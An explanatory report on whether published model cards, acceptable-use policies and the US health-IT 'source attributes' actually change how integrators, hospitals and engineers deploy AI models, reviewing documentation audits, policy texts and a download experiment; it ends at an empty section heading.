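# Do published intended-use and limitation statements constrain how AI models are deployed?

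## What are intended-use and limitation statements, and whom do they bind?

Intended-use and limitation statements are a developer's public descriptions of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model is for, which uses fall outside that purpose, and where the model is unreliable or untested. They usually appear in a technical document released with the model. Many developers also publish a list of forbidden uses, which customers accept as part of a contract. The two kinds of text often address the same topics, such as medical advice, but differ in legal weight.

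### The chain from developer to end user

A small company that wants to sell an algebra tutor for teenagers but cannot afford to train a model can rent one. Its app sends each pupil's question through an application programming interface (API) to a model on someone else's servers and displays the reply. The organisation that trained the model is the developer, the tutoring company is the integrator, and the pupil is the end user. The company often obtains the model through a host, which may be a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock or a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Some developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, of their models. The company could run such an open-weight model on its own machines, and the developer would never see the pupils' questions.

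The developer's contract is usually with the integrator. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the tutoring company and its users may use Claude models only in compliance with Anthropic's usage policy. The company must also warn its users that factual claims in the model's replies may be false and need checking. If a pupil breaks the rules, Anthropic may suspend the company's access, and the company must defend Anthropic against any third party who sues over the breach. The April 2025 version of xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* is more explicit about end users. It creates no direct contract between them and xAI, and it requires the integrator to put a "substantially consistent" acceptable-use policy into its own agreements with them. In practice, then, the pupil is bound mostly by the terms the tutoring company chose to pass on.

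Because the app serves minors, further guidance applies. Anthropic asks such companies for safeguards, which may include age checks, content filters and monitoring. It also requires them to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, and promises periodic audits. The wording is softer than it first looks, because Anthropic may ask a company with a high violation rate and no safeguards to add them, and may suspend the account if the company ignores the request or the violations continue.

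### Cards, policies and licences

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its intended uses, out-of-scope uses, performance and limitations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A card is not normally a contract.

An acceptable-use policy lists prohibited or conditional uses of a model. It binds users because the developer writes it into its terms of service or a licence, and it usually authorises the developer to punish breaches. For open-weight models, developers can use a behavioural-use licence, which is a copyright licence that permits use of the model only if the user avoids certain named uses. Meta released Llama 2 under such a licence, and Klyman (2024) notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried it. It is uncertain whether such licences would hold up in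 court, partly because copyright may not cover trained models at all.

An out-of-scope use on a card is less binding than a prohibited use in a policy because, according to Klyman, cards are not enforceable contracts, and licences and terms of service generally do not refer to them. For example, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote on the card of its GPT-NeoX-20B model that it "cannot be used for human-facing interactions without supervision". But Klyman lists the model as having no acceptable-use policy, and EleutherAI released it under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with no restrictions on use. The tutoring company could therefore let pupils use GPT-NeoX-20B without supervision and without breaching a licence or acceptable-use policy.

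An out-of-scope statement also differs in meaning from a prohibition. "Out of scope" means that the developer did not build or test the model for a purpose, and the integrator may be able to do that work itself. Microsoft's card for its small Phi-2 model lists production use "without evaluation" as out of scope, which amounts to an instruction to test first. A prohibition applies no matter how well the model performs.

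Some contracts incorporate limitation statements. Anthropic's includes a duty to warn users about false claims, but this covers factual error in general, and a specific weakness, such as one in geometry, would appear only in the model card. On paper, xAI's terms go further by allowing customers to use the service only in accordance with its technical documentation, so a limit stated there could arguably bind them.

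### What 30 developers prohibit

Klyman's study systematically compares these policies as they stood in April 2024. Klyman started from an existing list of developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. For each developer, Klyman looked for use restrictions first in the terms of service, then in the main model's licence, then in any separate document that either made binding. This produced 30 policies, 12 from developers that release their main model's weights and 18 from developers that do not.

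Klyman first read every policy line by line and listed the distinct prohibited uses, counting "generating" and "promoting" spam as one. Klyman then reread each line and assigned it to a category only if the wording was nearly identical. The resulting grid covers 127 prohibited uses and 30 developers, with a 1 where a developer's policy explicitly mentions the use and a 0 elsewhere.

The kinds of content that the policies most often prohibit by name are misinformation and harassment, with 26 policies each, followed by privacy violations, discrimination and harm to children, with 21 each. Only nine policies restrict political content, eight medical advice and seven weapons. The developers differ just as much in how many uses they name:

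| Developer | Weights of main model | Prohibited uses named (of 127) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | closed | 69 |
| OpenAI | closed | 46 |
| Cohere | closed | 46 |
| Meta | open | 44 |
| Stability AI | open | 44 |
| Perplexity | closed | 12 |
| Together | open | 7 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | open | 6 |

Open-weight developers list slightly more prohibited uses on average (24.5 against 20). One of Klyman's explanations is that a long list places little burden on them, because they often cannot enforce it against individual users.

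These counts measure wording more than strictness. All 30 policies forbid unlawful content, so the Technology Innovation Institute's six items still rule out fraud wherever fraud is a crime. The coding also groups prohibitions only when their wording is nearly identical, so two that a lawyer would read as equivalent can appear in different rows. This probably makes the policies look more different than they are.

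Even so, the policies differ widely. Klyman measured agreement as the share of the 127 categories on which two policies match, either because both name the use or because neither does. Two short policies will almost always score high on this measure. Those of Together and the Technology Innovation Institute, for example, would match on about 90% of categories even if their lists had no item in common. Anthropic's policy matched those of AI21 Labs, Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI on less than 60% of categories, so it differed from each of them on more than 50.

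Amazon's cloud business distributed models from all seven of these developers. To honour each policy, it would need to enforce several substantially different sets of rules, with different filters for each. It could instead apply the strictest rule in every category to all the models, even when a model's developer allows the use that the rule prohibits. Klyman found little evidence that hosts had used the available tools to enforce developers' policies. The contracts between developers and hosts are mostly private, so it is also unclear how far they alter the published rules.

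### The policies in force at the end of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their policies since Klyman's count. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. The policy covers anyone who submits inputs, including customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider and the end users of other companies' products. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) explains to German product teams that the policy binds a company using Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud just as it binds a direct customer.

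Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has three layers. The first prohibits some uses for everyone, including weapons development, tracking people without their consent, and making or suggesting decisions about whom the police should investigate or arrest. The second sets conditions for recommendations in eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, credit, housing, employment and education. A qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone relies on it, and the person affected must be told that AI played a part. Separate conditions apply when the model controls machinery that could hurt someone. The third layer covers particular products, such as consumer chatbots and services for minors. Anthropic may warn users who breach the policy, or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access.

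Most of this doesn't affect the algebra tutor, because the high-risk rules exclude general educational content such as explaining how to factor a quadratic. But if a school wants to use the same app to mark the written exam that decides who graduates, that use is high-risk. A qualified person then has to review the marks, and the pupils have to know that AI produced them.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, are shorter but have a similar structure. OpenAI prohibits weapons development, academic dishonesty and political campaigning, among other things. It also bars the automation of high-stakes actions in areas such as education, employment, credit and medicine "without human review". Customers who break the rules may lose access but can appeal. A new rule requires platforms to get OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, but exempts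 apps that only build on a model.

The two policies still differ in ways that affect integrators. A supplier of police software may not use Claude to recommend an arrest, whereas OpenAI allows law-enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved, subject to its other rules. OpenAI is stricter on political campaigning, which it forbids outright, while Anthropic, as Cornelißen notes, has dropped its blanket ban on personalised appeals to voters and now concentrates on deception. Both companies also reserve the right to make exceptions, Anthropic for certain government customers and OpenAI for specific partners, so the public policies are an incomplete record of what any given customer may do.

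### What it would mean for a statement to constrain

A statement constrains deployment only if an integrator acts differently because of it. The tutoring company complies with the ban on weapons development, but the ban has not constrained it, because the company never planned to develop weapons. The rules on exams would constrain the company if they led it to drop the exam product or hire a teacher to check the marks.

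This can happen in four ways. The first is information, where the company reads on a card that the model is weak at geometry and leaves geometry out of the app. The second is contract, where the company fears losing access or being sued. Similar pressure can come from people other than the developer. Cornelißen points out that once a rule is explicit in the text, a product team's own customers or legal department can hold the team to it.

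The third route is technical blocking. Developers train models to refuse requests that would violate their policies, and some add filters. These blocks can constrain an integrator who has never read the policy, but if the developer would have built them anyway, the published statement had no effect. The same problem arises with the fourth route, legal duty. Anthropic tells companies that serve minors to comply with the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, but the Act binds those companies regardless. The statement itself matters only where the law gives it a role. For instance, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies to integrators, although, as Klyman observes, it does not require developers to enforce them.

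Klyman expects that companies will probably comply because their lawyers avoid risk, but also that some developers may publish policies largely as public relations, since a policy that nobody enforces places no burden on the developer. Both expectations are plausible, but the study doesn't show whether either is right because it examined the policies and not the products that integrators built.

Counting violations doesn't show whether a rule constrains deployment either. Suppose a rule prohibits marking graduation exams without human review, and reporters find 50 tutoring apps that do so. If only 60 apps mark such exams, the rule is close to worthless. If 50,000 do, nearly all of them may be complying, and some may be doing so because of the rule. Reporters also can't count the integrators that read the rule and dropped their plans. Some apparent violations may be exceptions that the developer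 granted privately.

A record of no enforcement is no more informative. Klyman mentions that Google had disclosed taking no enforcement actions under its generative AI policy. A company could report this because every user complied or because it never looked for violations.

Nobody knows the total number of deployments of open-weight models, because anyone can run a copy in private. Developers that rent out their models are better placed to count them. OpenAI used to require customers to register their applications, which gave it something close to a list. According to the changelog in its policies, OpenAI ended that requirement on 9 November 2022 and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. Without such a list, more useful evidence comes from comparing what people choose with and without a model card, comparing what integrators do before and after a rule changes, or finding a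 documented case in which a company altered a product and gave the statement as its reason.

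## How often do model cards state limits, and what changes when a card is added?

An integrator can learn about a weakness from a model card only if the developer has written it down. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) made what was then the largest count of how often developers do so. They collected all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 and found cards in 32,111 of them (42.8%, though they also give the figure as 44.2%). The models with cards drew 90.5% of all downloads, so an integrator who picked a popular model would usually have found some kind of card.

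Most of those cards had no limitations section. Liang and colleagues sorted each card's text into standard sections by searching headings and contents for keywords. They then used topic modelling, which groups sentences of similar meaning, to see what developers wrote in each section.

| Content | All cards | 100 most downloaded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training section | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations section | 17.4% | 39% |
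| Evaluation section | 15.4% | 47% |
| *Of filled-in limitations sections:* weaknesses of the data | 30.1% | 51.4% |
| weaknesses of the model | 27.2% | 54.0% |
| disclaimers | 11.6% | 89.2% |
| *Of filled-in "uses" sections:* misapplications | 8.1% | 44.6% |

The lower rows are shares of sections, so the shares of all cards are smaller. Disclaimers appeared in about 2% of all cards and in about 35 of the top 100. Some disclaimers state a real limit on use, such as that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool. Others only assign responsibility for managing the risks to the companies that deploy the model. A card can therefore have a limitations section without describing any particular weakness.

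The share of cards with a limitations section also fell, by roughly 0.28 percentage points a week after adjustment for the type of model. Liang and colleagues read this as growing reluctance to discuss limits, but automation may explain part of it. Some model-building tools were writing parts of the cards, including about 85% of the environmental-impact sections. If software was producing more and more cards with little besides training settings, the share with limitations would have dropped even if people had not become more reluctant to discuss them.

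### What people found when they read the cards

A keyword search can miss an unusually worded warning, and it can't show whether a section is useful. Two smaller audits used human readers instead.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, used 22 yes-or-no questions to assess 132 documents: 50 Hugging Face cards, 24 cards from the code-sharing site GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 GitHub documents that did not mention model cards. More than half the documents explained what the model was for, but only 32% described situations in which people should not use it. The company and GitHub cards generally covered more than the Hugging Face cards, which covered about as much as the documents that did not claim to be model cards. Hugging Face labels every model's description a "model card", but this had apparently not changed what developers wrote.

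Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, drew a random sample of 378 Hugging Face cards from July 2022. An intended-use heading appeared in 52.4% of the cards, but 31% of all cards had the heading with nothing under it, so only about one in five had any text on intended use. The "ethical considerations" and "caveats and recommendations" sections from Mitchell's original proposal each appeared in one card (0.3%).

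The three teams counted different things, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 17.4% that Liang and colleagues found for limitations. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues looked for the sections of the original template, while Liang and colleagues accepted any passage with the right keywords. Bhat and colleagues sampled only Hugging Face models with more than 5,000 downloads a month and added company cards, which tend to be better. All three found that developers describe what a model does much more often than where it fails.

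### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Popular models now almost always have a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found cards for 498. About 75% had safety-related content, and 21% referred to an acceptable-use policy. Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, have a usage policy, but their cards don't mention it.

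Safety-related content is a broad category here, because Chae and colleagues counted keywords from a list of risks published by the US standards agency NIST. The most common group was information security, so a card could count as having safety-related content without identifying any tasks the model does badly.

Smaller reviews of recent cards give similar rates. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards, using a keyword check. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read 100 Hugging Face cards and found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. They also found that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. Usage information appeared under 97 different headings, which makes it hard for integrators or software to compare models.

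Less popular models are still poorly documented. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic extraction tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool found technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. The 16.7% is not comparable to the 17.4% from 2022, because Erfan and colleagues counted models rather than cards and depended on the tool. The tool found no statement of intended use for any model, which can't be right given what human readers have found, so it probably missed some limitations too. The differences between groups of models are more informative. The tool found limitations for 49% of models whose developers cited a paper and named their training data, and for 7% of models whose developers did neither.

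Popularity matters less than the 2022 gap between the top 100 models and the rest would suggest. Among the 500 most-downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between downloads and the amount of governance-related text. Bhat and colleagues also found no significant difference between the most popular Hugging Face models and the moderately popular ones. The developer did predict the amount of this text. Meta and Google used many safety terms and Alibaba used few, regardless of how often a given model was downloaded.

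Developers of the leading closed models publish much longer documents, often called system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed these documents for GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, along with Meta's documentation for the open-weight Llama 4. OpenAI's documentation had the most extensive safety evaluations, including tests by outside organisations, and Anthropic's had the most detail on the behaviour of the whole system.

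Much of this concerns dangerous capabilities, but an integrator with an ordinary product needs to know more about ordinary errors. Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models score the public documentation of 50 AI models by majority vote. Documentation of hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, was worth four points per model, and the 50 models lost 124 of the 200 points available. Hallucination is probably the limitation that matters most for the company with the algebra tutor.

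*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a regular assessment of developers led from Stanford University, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Part of the fall comes from new indicators and newly added companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

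The index has also become a worse guide to limitation statements, because Wan and colleagues merged what had been a separate group of indicators for limitations into "risks". A company can also score low on the index despite publishing a lot of safety documentation. xAI scored 14 out of 100 on the index but about 80% on the scale of Mamirov and colleagues, which gives 45% of its weight to safety evaluations and critical risks. In the index, 10 of the 100 indicators are in the groups for risks and model mitigations, while 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model.

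None of the newer audits repeats the method of Liang and colleagues, so the findings don't establish a clear trend from 2022 to 2026. Cards seem to have become nearly universal among popular models, and more of them seem to mention risk, but there is little evidence that the typical statement has become more precise.

### Vague limits and testable limits

Liang and colleagues quote a warning from a real model card that the model "may not generalize well for all use cases". This is true of every model, so no test result could contradict it, and it doesn't help an integrator decide which inputs to test first. Chae and colleagues call such statements non-operational. Their example is a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", which doesn't explain how the developer tested for it or when the failures occur.

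Bhat and colleagues found a much better example in the card for PeopleNet, a model from the chip maker NVIDIA that detects people, bags and faces in camera images. NVIDIA specifies colour input images of 960 by 544 pixels and warns that the model may perform poorly on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden or cut off, and in dark conditions.

Suppose a shop wants to use PeopleNet to count customers from a ceiling camera that records at 1920 by 1080 pixels. Shrinking the picture to fit the model halves its width and height, so a face 16 pixels across reaches the model at 8 pixels, below NVIDIA's limit. The shop can work this out before installing anything, then move the camera closer or crop the picture. It can also collect images of customers half hidden behind shelves and measure how many the model misses, and it can put a minimum light level in its installation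 manual. The shop knows from the stated limits which conditions to test, but it still has to run the tests because the limits don't show how quickly accuracy drops beyond them.

An outsider could also check whether the shop had stayed within the limits, which nobody could do with the sentence about generalising. This may be the more important difference in whether statements constrain deployment, since a limit is very hard to enforce if nobody could ever show that a deployment had exceeded it.

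Developers can state testable limits for language models too. On one summarising model's card, the developer warns that the summary may leave out anything after the first 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). An integrator can count the tokens in a document and split it if it is too long. It is harder to be this exact about a general-purpose chatbot, where the relevant limit might be an error rate on school algebra.

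An error rate is useful to an integrator only if they can reproduce it, and published results seldom include enough detail for that. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 100,000 reported results for 5,816 models. Of these, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the settings used to generate the answers. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same model and test, the outside evaluators supplied the details 16.6% of the time and the developers never did.

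A developer may also change a model after the companies renting it have read its card. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked the public documentation of nine developers that sell access to their models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering a request was the one described in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for example, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has replaced the underlying model several times. A company that tested the first version against its stated limits would have had to notice each change and test again.

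### An experiment that added cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a card changes how many people download a model. From the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, they selected 42 that were created in 2021 or 2022 and had no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged 597 words and took an average of 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 of them in the week of 7 November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. As controls, they randomly drew 92 models that met the same criteria and left them unchanged.

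They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload. To stop the biggest models from dominating, they divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that a value of 1.10 means a rise of 10%. They then fitted a standard difference-in-differences equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × Treated + β₂ × After + β₃ × (Treated × After)

Y is a model's scaled downloads. "Treated" is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for controls, and "After" is 1 for the later three weeks and 0 for the earlier three. The four coefficients then have these meanings:

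- β₀ is the controls' average before the upload, which the scaling fixes at 1.
- β₁ is the gap between the two groups before the upload, which the scaling fixes at 0.
- β₂ is the change among the controls, which captures anything that affected all models, such as a holiday.
- β₃ is the additional change among models that received a card. It is the estimated effect of the card, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same proportion.

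In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.4% for the controls and 2.2% for the models with new cards, so β₃ is about −0.002, or no effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) for the models with new cards and did not change significantly for the controls. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

Liang and colleagues' suggestion that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch is unconvincing. The holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison with controls should have removed any general slump in downloads.

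A better reason for caution is that the second batch had only 16 models. Its confidence interval is about five times as wide as the first batch's, much more than the smaller number of models would explain. Downloads must have varied a great deal among those 16, and a few models may account for most of the rise. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomised studies. The experiment is weak evidence that a card makes a model more popular.

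Even if the 29% increase in downloads is reliable, it would not show that the stated limits had any influence. Each new card added all its sections at once, including descriptions that may have made the model easier to find or try, so nobody can tell which part attracted the extra downloads. Downloads also measure only adoption, and Liang and colleagues did not observe how people then used the models. The extra users may have kept to the intended uses or ignored them.

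An effective limitation statement may not raise downloads. If a tutoring company read on a new card that a model was weak at geometry and chose a different model, the card would have served its purpose even though it led to one fewer download.

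## Do the people who choose and use models read the statements?

A developer's stated limitation has to reach someone who can act on it. In a hospital, that might be the doctor who sees a model's prediction or the committee that decided to switch the model on. Since January 2025, US rules for hospital software have required vendors to supply such statements in a standard form, so hospitals are a useful place to check whether doctors or committees read them.

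### What health-record vendors had to disclose

American hospitals keep patient data in electronic health-record software from vendors such as Epic and Oracle. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for this software. The programme is voluntary for vendors, but nearly all hospitals use certified software because they need it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

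ONC's HTI-1 rule, finalised in late 2023, required vendors of certified software to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool the software included. Typical tools are an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and a score for the risk that a patient will return to hospital soon after discharge. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes covered who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how well it performed, and how the vendor would monitor it. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an essay in The Regulatory Review, lists nine categories of attribute, including "cautioned out-of-scope use".

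This is essentially a compulsory model card. Unlike with voluntary cards, vendors could not leave out the section on limits, and users could find the information inside the software they already worked with. People should therefore have been at least as likely to read these limitation statements as any others.

ONC has now withdrawn the requirement through a second rule, HTI-5. The final version, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), appeared on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later. It cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises another seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). For predictive tools, vendors no longer have to display the source attributes or keep them up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC also dropped the requirement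 that vendors manage the risks of these tools.

### The agency's evidence about clinicians

ONC, then named ASTP/ONC, explained its reasoning in the proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025). Its reasoning was partly political. President Trump had revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety and told agencies to review actions taken under it. ONC noted that it had first proposed the source attributes more than six months before the revoked order was issued, but said that many of their aims matched it.

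The agency also questioned whether the attributes worked. Vendors had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information while caring for patients. It said it had "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any attribute. It also had no public evidence that the information had led any hospital to remove a poor algorithm or test an algorithm on its own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals and health professionals.

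The vendors' report is plausible, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert has a patient to look after and is unlikely to stop and read about what was in the training data. But it is weak evidence. The agency's source was a letter that the vendors' trade association sent on 16 April 2025, only 15 weeks after the requirement began. The vendors also had a commercial reason to want the requirement removed, and they complained in the same letter that it did not apply to technology companies selling similar tools outside the certification programme. The EHR Association (2026) later welcomed the final rule, saying that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

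The proposal does not include a count of how often clinicians opened the source attributes, even though ASTP/ONC had usage data for other features. To show that clinicians used a function for reconciling a patient's records from different sources, the agency cited vendors' own test results for 2024. Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications, and clinicians using Oracle's software were rejecting 2.69 million medication entries from outside sources each month. A similar count for the source attributes would have helped considerably to show whether clinicians read them.

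The agency found no example, but nobody had to publish one. A hospital committee that rejected a tool after reading an attribute would normally record this in its minutes, which outsiders don't see. The agency could therefore have found no example whether people read the attributes a fair amount or not at all.

The agency also judged the benefits very early. In HTI-1 it had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis prediction alone, because it expected hospitals to compare tools, choose more accurate ones and treat more patients in time. It published its proposal to drop the requirement on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the first hospitals could have seen an attribute. That was probably too little time for many hospitals to complete a purchase, let alone for a researcher to measure and publish the effect on patients.

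ONC kept its position in the final rule. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the medical-device regulator and anti-discrimination rules. The summary gives no figure for "rarely". Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, calls the display "a screen nobody read", which is a stronger claim than the evidence in the proposed rule supports.

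Few clinicians probably read this material while treating patients. The vendors said so, the working conditions make it likely, and even Nonalgorithmic, which criticises the removal, agrees. But nobody has published a measurement of how many do.

### Hospital buyers and safety committees

Critics of the removal argue that ONC considered the wrong readers. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some commenters said the real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. The essay in The Regulatory Review, by the founder of a company called Precoh, also argues that the attributes were never mainly for bedside clinicians, and that procurement officers, compliance leads and quality committees needed them to compare vendors and audit tools already in use.

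The critics are only partly right about the original purpose. ASTP/ONC described HTI-1 as based on the assumption that the information would help both organisations and health professionals decide whether to "implement or use" a tool. A committee decides whether to implement a tool, but a clinician often decides whether to use it. The critics are still right that evidence about clinicians can't settle whether the attributes were useful to committees.

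Usage figures could easily mislead. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians and a separate committee of five that approves predictive tools. All five members read the page listing a new sepsis alert's attributes and decide to use the alert only on adult wards, because the vendor tested it only on adults. None of the clinicians opens the page. The software's log would record views by 5 of 2,005 users, or 0.25%. Judged by its number of readers, the page would seem worth deleting, even though it had changed how the hospital deployed the model.

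Committees can also act on information that clinicians can do little with. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the US used to select patients for intensive support. It used patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their medical need. Because Black patients tended to have less access to care, and so lower costs, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A nurse who read on a card that the tool predicted cost could have done little about it, but a purchasing committee could have asked the vendor for a version that predicted illness, or bought something else.

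None of this shows that committees did read the attributes. The critics' best evidence comes from the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, which wrote to the health department in February 2026 to oppose the change. The office had been investigating hospitals' use of commercial decision tools since August 2022. Many hospitals told it that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and said that important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but had not checked whether this affected bias.

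The California Department of Justice concludes that hospitals want this information and struggle to get it. It also cites a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. Support was particularly strong for publishing models' limitations and risks. The coalition has put its own model cards into use in 36 health systems.

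These findings show that respondents want transparency, but not that they read the statements. People who join a coalition on health AI are likely to say that transparency matters, and the respondents included technology companies and academics as well as hospitals. The hospital inquiry began more than two years before vendors had to show the source attributes, so at least some of what hospitals reported may describe the situation that HTI-1 was meant to fix. The letter gives no case of a hospital rejecting, limiting or testing a tool because of something in a source attribute. The inquiry could also count against the critics, because hospitals that were content to rely on a vendor's assurance of fairness might have treated a page of attributes as one more assurance.

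Many hospitals do examine their models, however. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 national hospital survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 79% of those got models from their health-record vendor. Of the hospitals using models, 61% said they had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% said they had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to run these checks. The survey predates the source attributes and relies on self-reports, but it suggests that many hospitals had staff who could have used a statement of limits, and that poorer hospitals had fewer such staff.

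Hospital compliance staff have a further reason to read the statements, because federal anti-discrimination rules require healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use factors such as race, sex or age. The California Department of Justice argues that this becomes much harder without the attributes. Staff who have to find this out will probably read the statements more reliably than clinicians, who can choose whether to click on a link.

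The evidence indicates that committees and buyers want statements of limits and that many hospitals can use them. It is unknown whether they read the statements they received between 2025 and 2026, and ONC removed the requirement without finding out.

### What happens when hospitals have to ask

From late December, a hospital that wants the information will have to get it from the vendor itself. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates a model. Whether hospitals do this will reveal more than any survey about how much they value the attributes. It will be hard to maintain that nobody valued them if large hospital systems use their bargaining power to get them, but ONC's view will look better if hardly any do.

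The test will be fairer for large buyers than for small ones. ONC had also proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria, but Gayed reports that ONC dropped this plan after most commenters objected. Healthcare providers feared that they would have to check for themselves whether software had privacy and security features. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they had the least power to get them written into a contract.

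The same argument applies to information about models, but ONC did not accept it there. One could defend the difference, since a security feature such as an automatic record of who opened a patient's file protects a hospital even if nobody there has read about it. A statement of limits helps only if someone reads it, understands it and has the authority to change something. ONC's doubts about readers were therefore relevant, although its evidence about them was weak.

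The Regulatory Review essay suggests instead keeping the attributes but making them readable by software, so that hospital committees, insurers and accreditation bodies could check them continuously. A hospital could then receive a notice when a vendor changed a tool's intended patients, without anyone having to remember to look. Reading the statements would take less work, though someone would still have to decide what to do about the notice. The California Department of Justice likewise argues that if some providers find the cards hard to use, the agency should revise them rather than abolish them.

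### Engineers and analysts

Outside hospitals, the people who choose models are often engineers. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners about how they select and reuse models that others have trained. The practitioners cared about attributes including provenance (who made the model and from what), reproducibility (whether they could obtain the published results) and portability (whether the model would run in their own setting). They complained about missing information and models that performed worse than their developers had claimed.

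Stated limitations are not among those three attributes, although the practitioners did regard a model's risks as a difficulty. This is consistent with engineers using documentation to shortlist models and then trying them out. Engineers who have learned to distrust developers' performance figures have good reason to rely on tests. A limit as specific as NVIDIA's for PeopleNet could still guide those tests. The study describes how some engineers choose, but 12 interviews are too few to show how common each habit is.

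In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) note that developers write documentation mainly for machine learning experts, while analysts without that training increasingly use the models. In two studies with 30 people in total, they showed participants standard cards and interactive ones, which let readers try the model on examples. The first study was with experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and the second was with analysts who used models in their work but were not experts. Participants talked through their reactions as they explored the cards.

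Crisan and colleagues concluded that careful design and interactivity matter for helping non-experts find their way around a model. Interaction might be especially helpful for communicating a model's limits. A teacher at the algebra-tutoring company might skip a sentence about weak geometry, but would probably notice the problem after typing in three geometry questions and getting two wrong answers.

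However, the researchers gave participants the cards and asked for their opinions. Studies of this kind can show whether people understand a card and what they would like from it, but not how many would have opened it on a working day with a deadline, which is what ONC and its critics disagree about. The download experiment on 42 Hugging Face models recorded what people chose but not what they read.

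### Who becomes responsible once a limit is published

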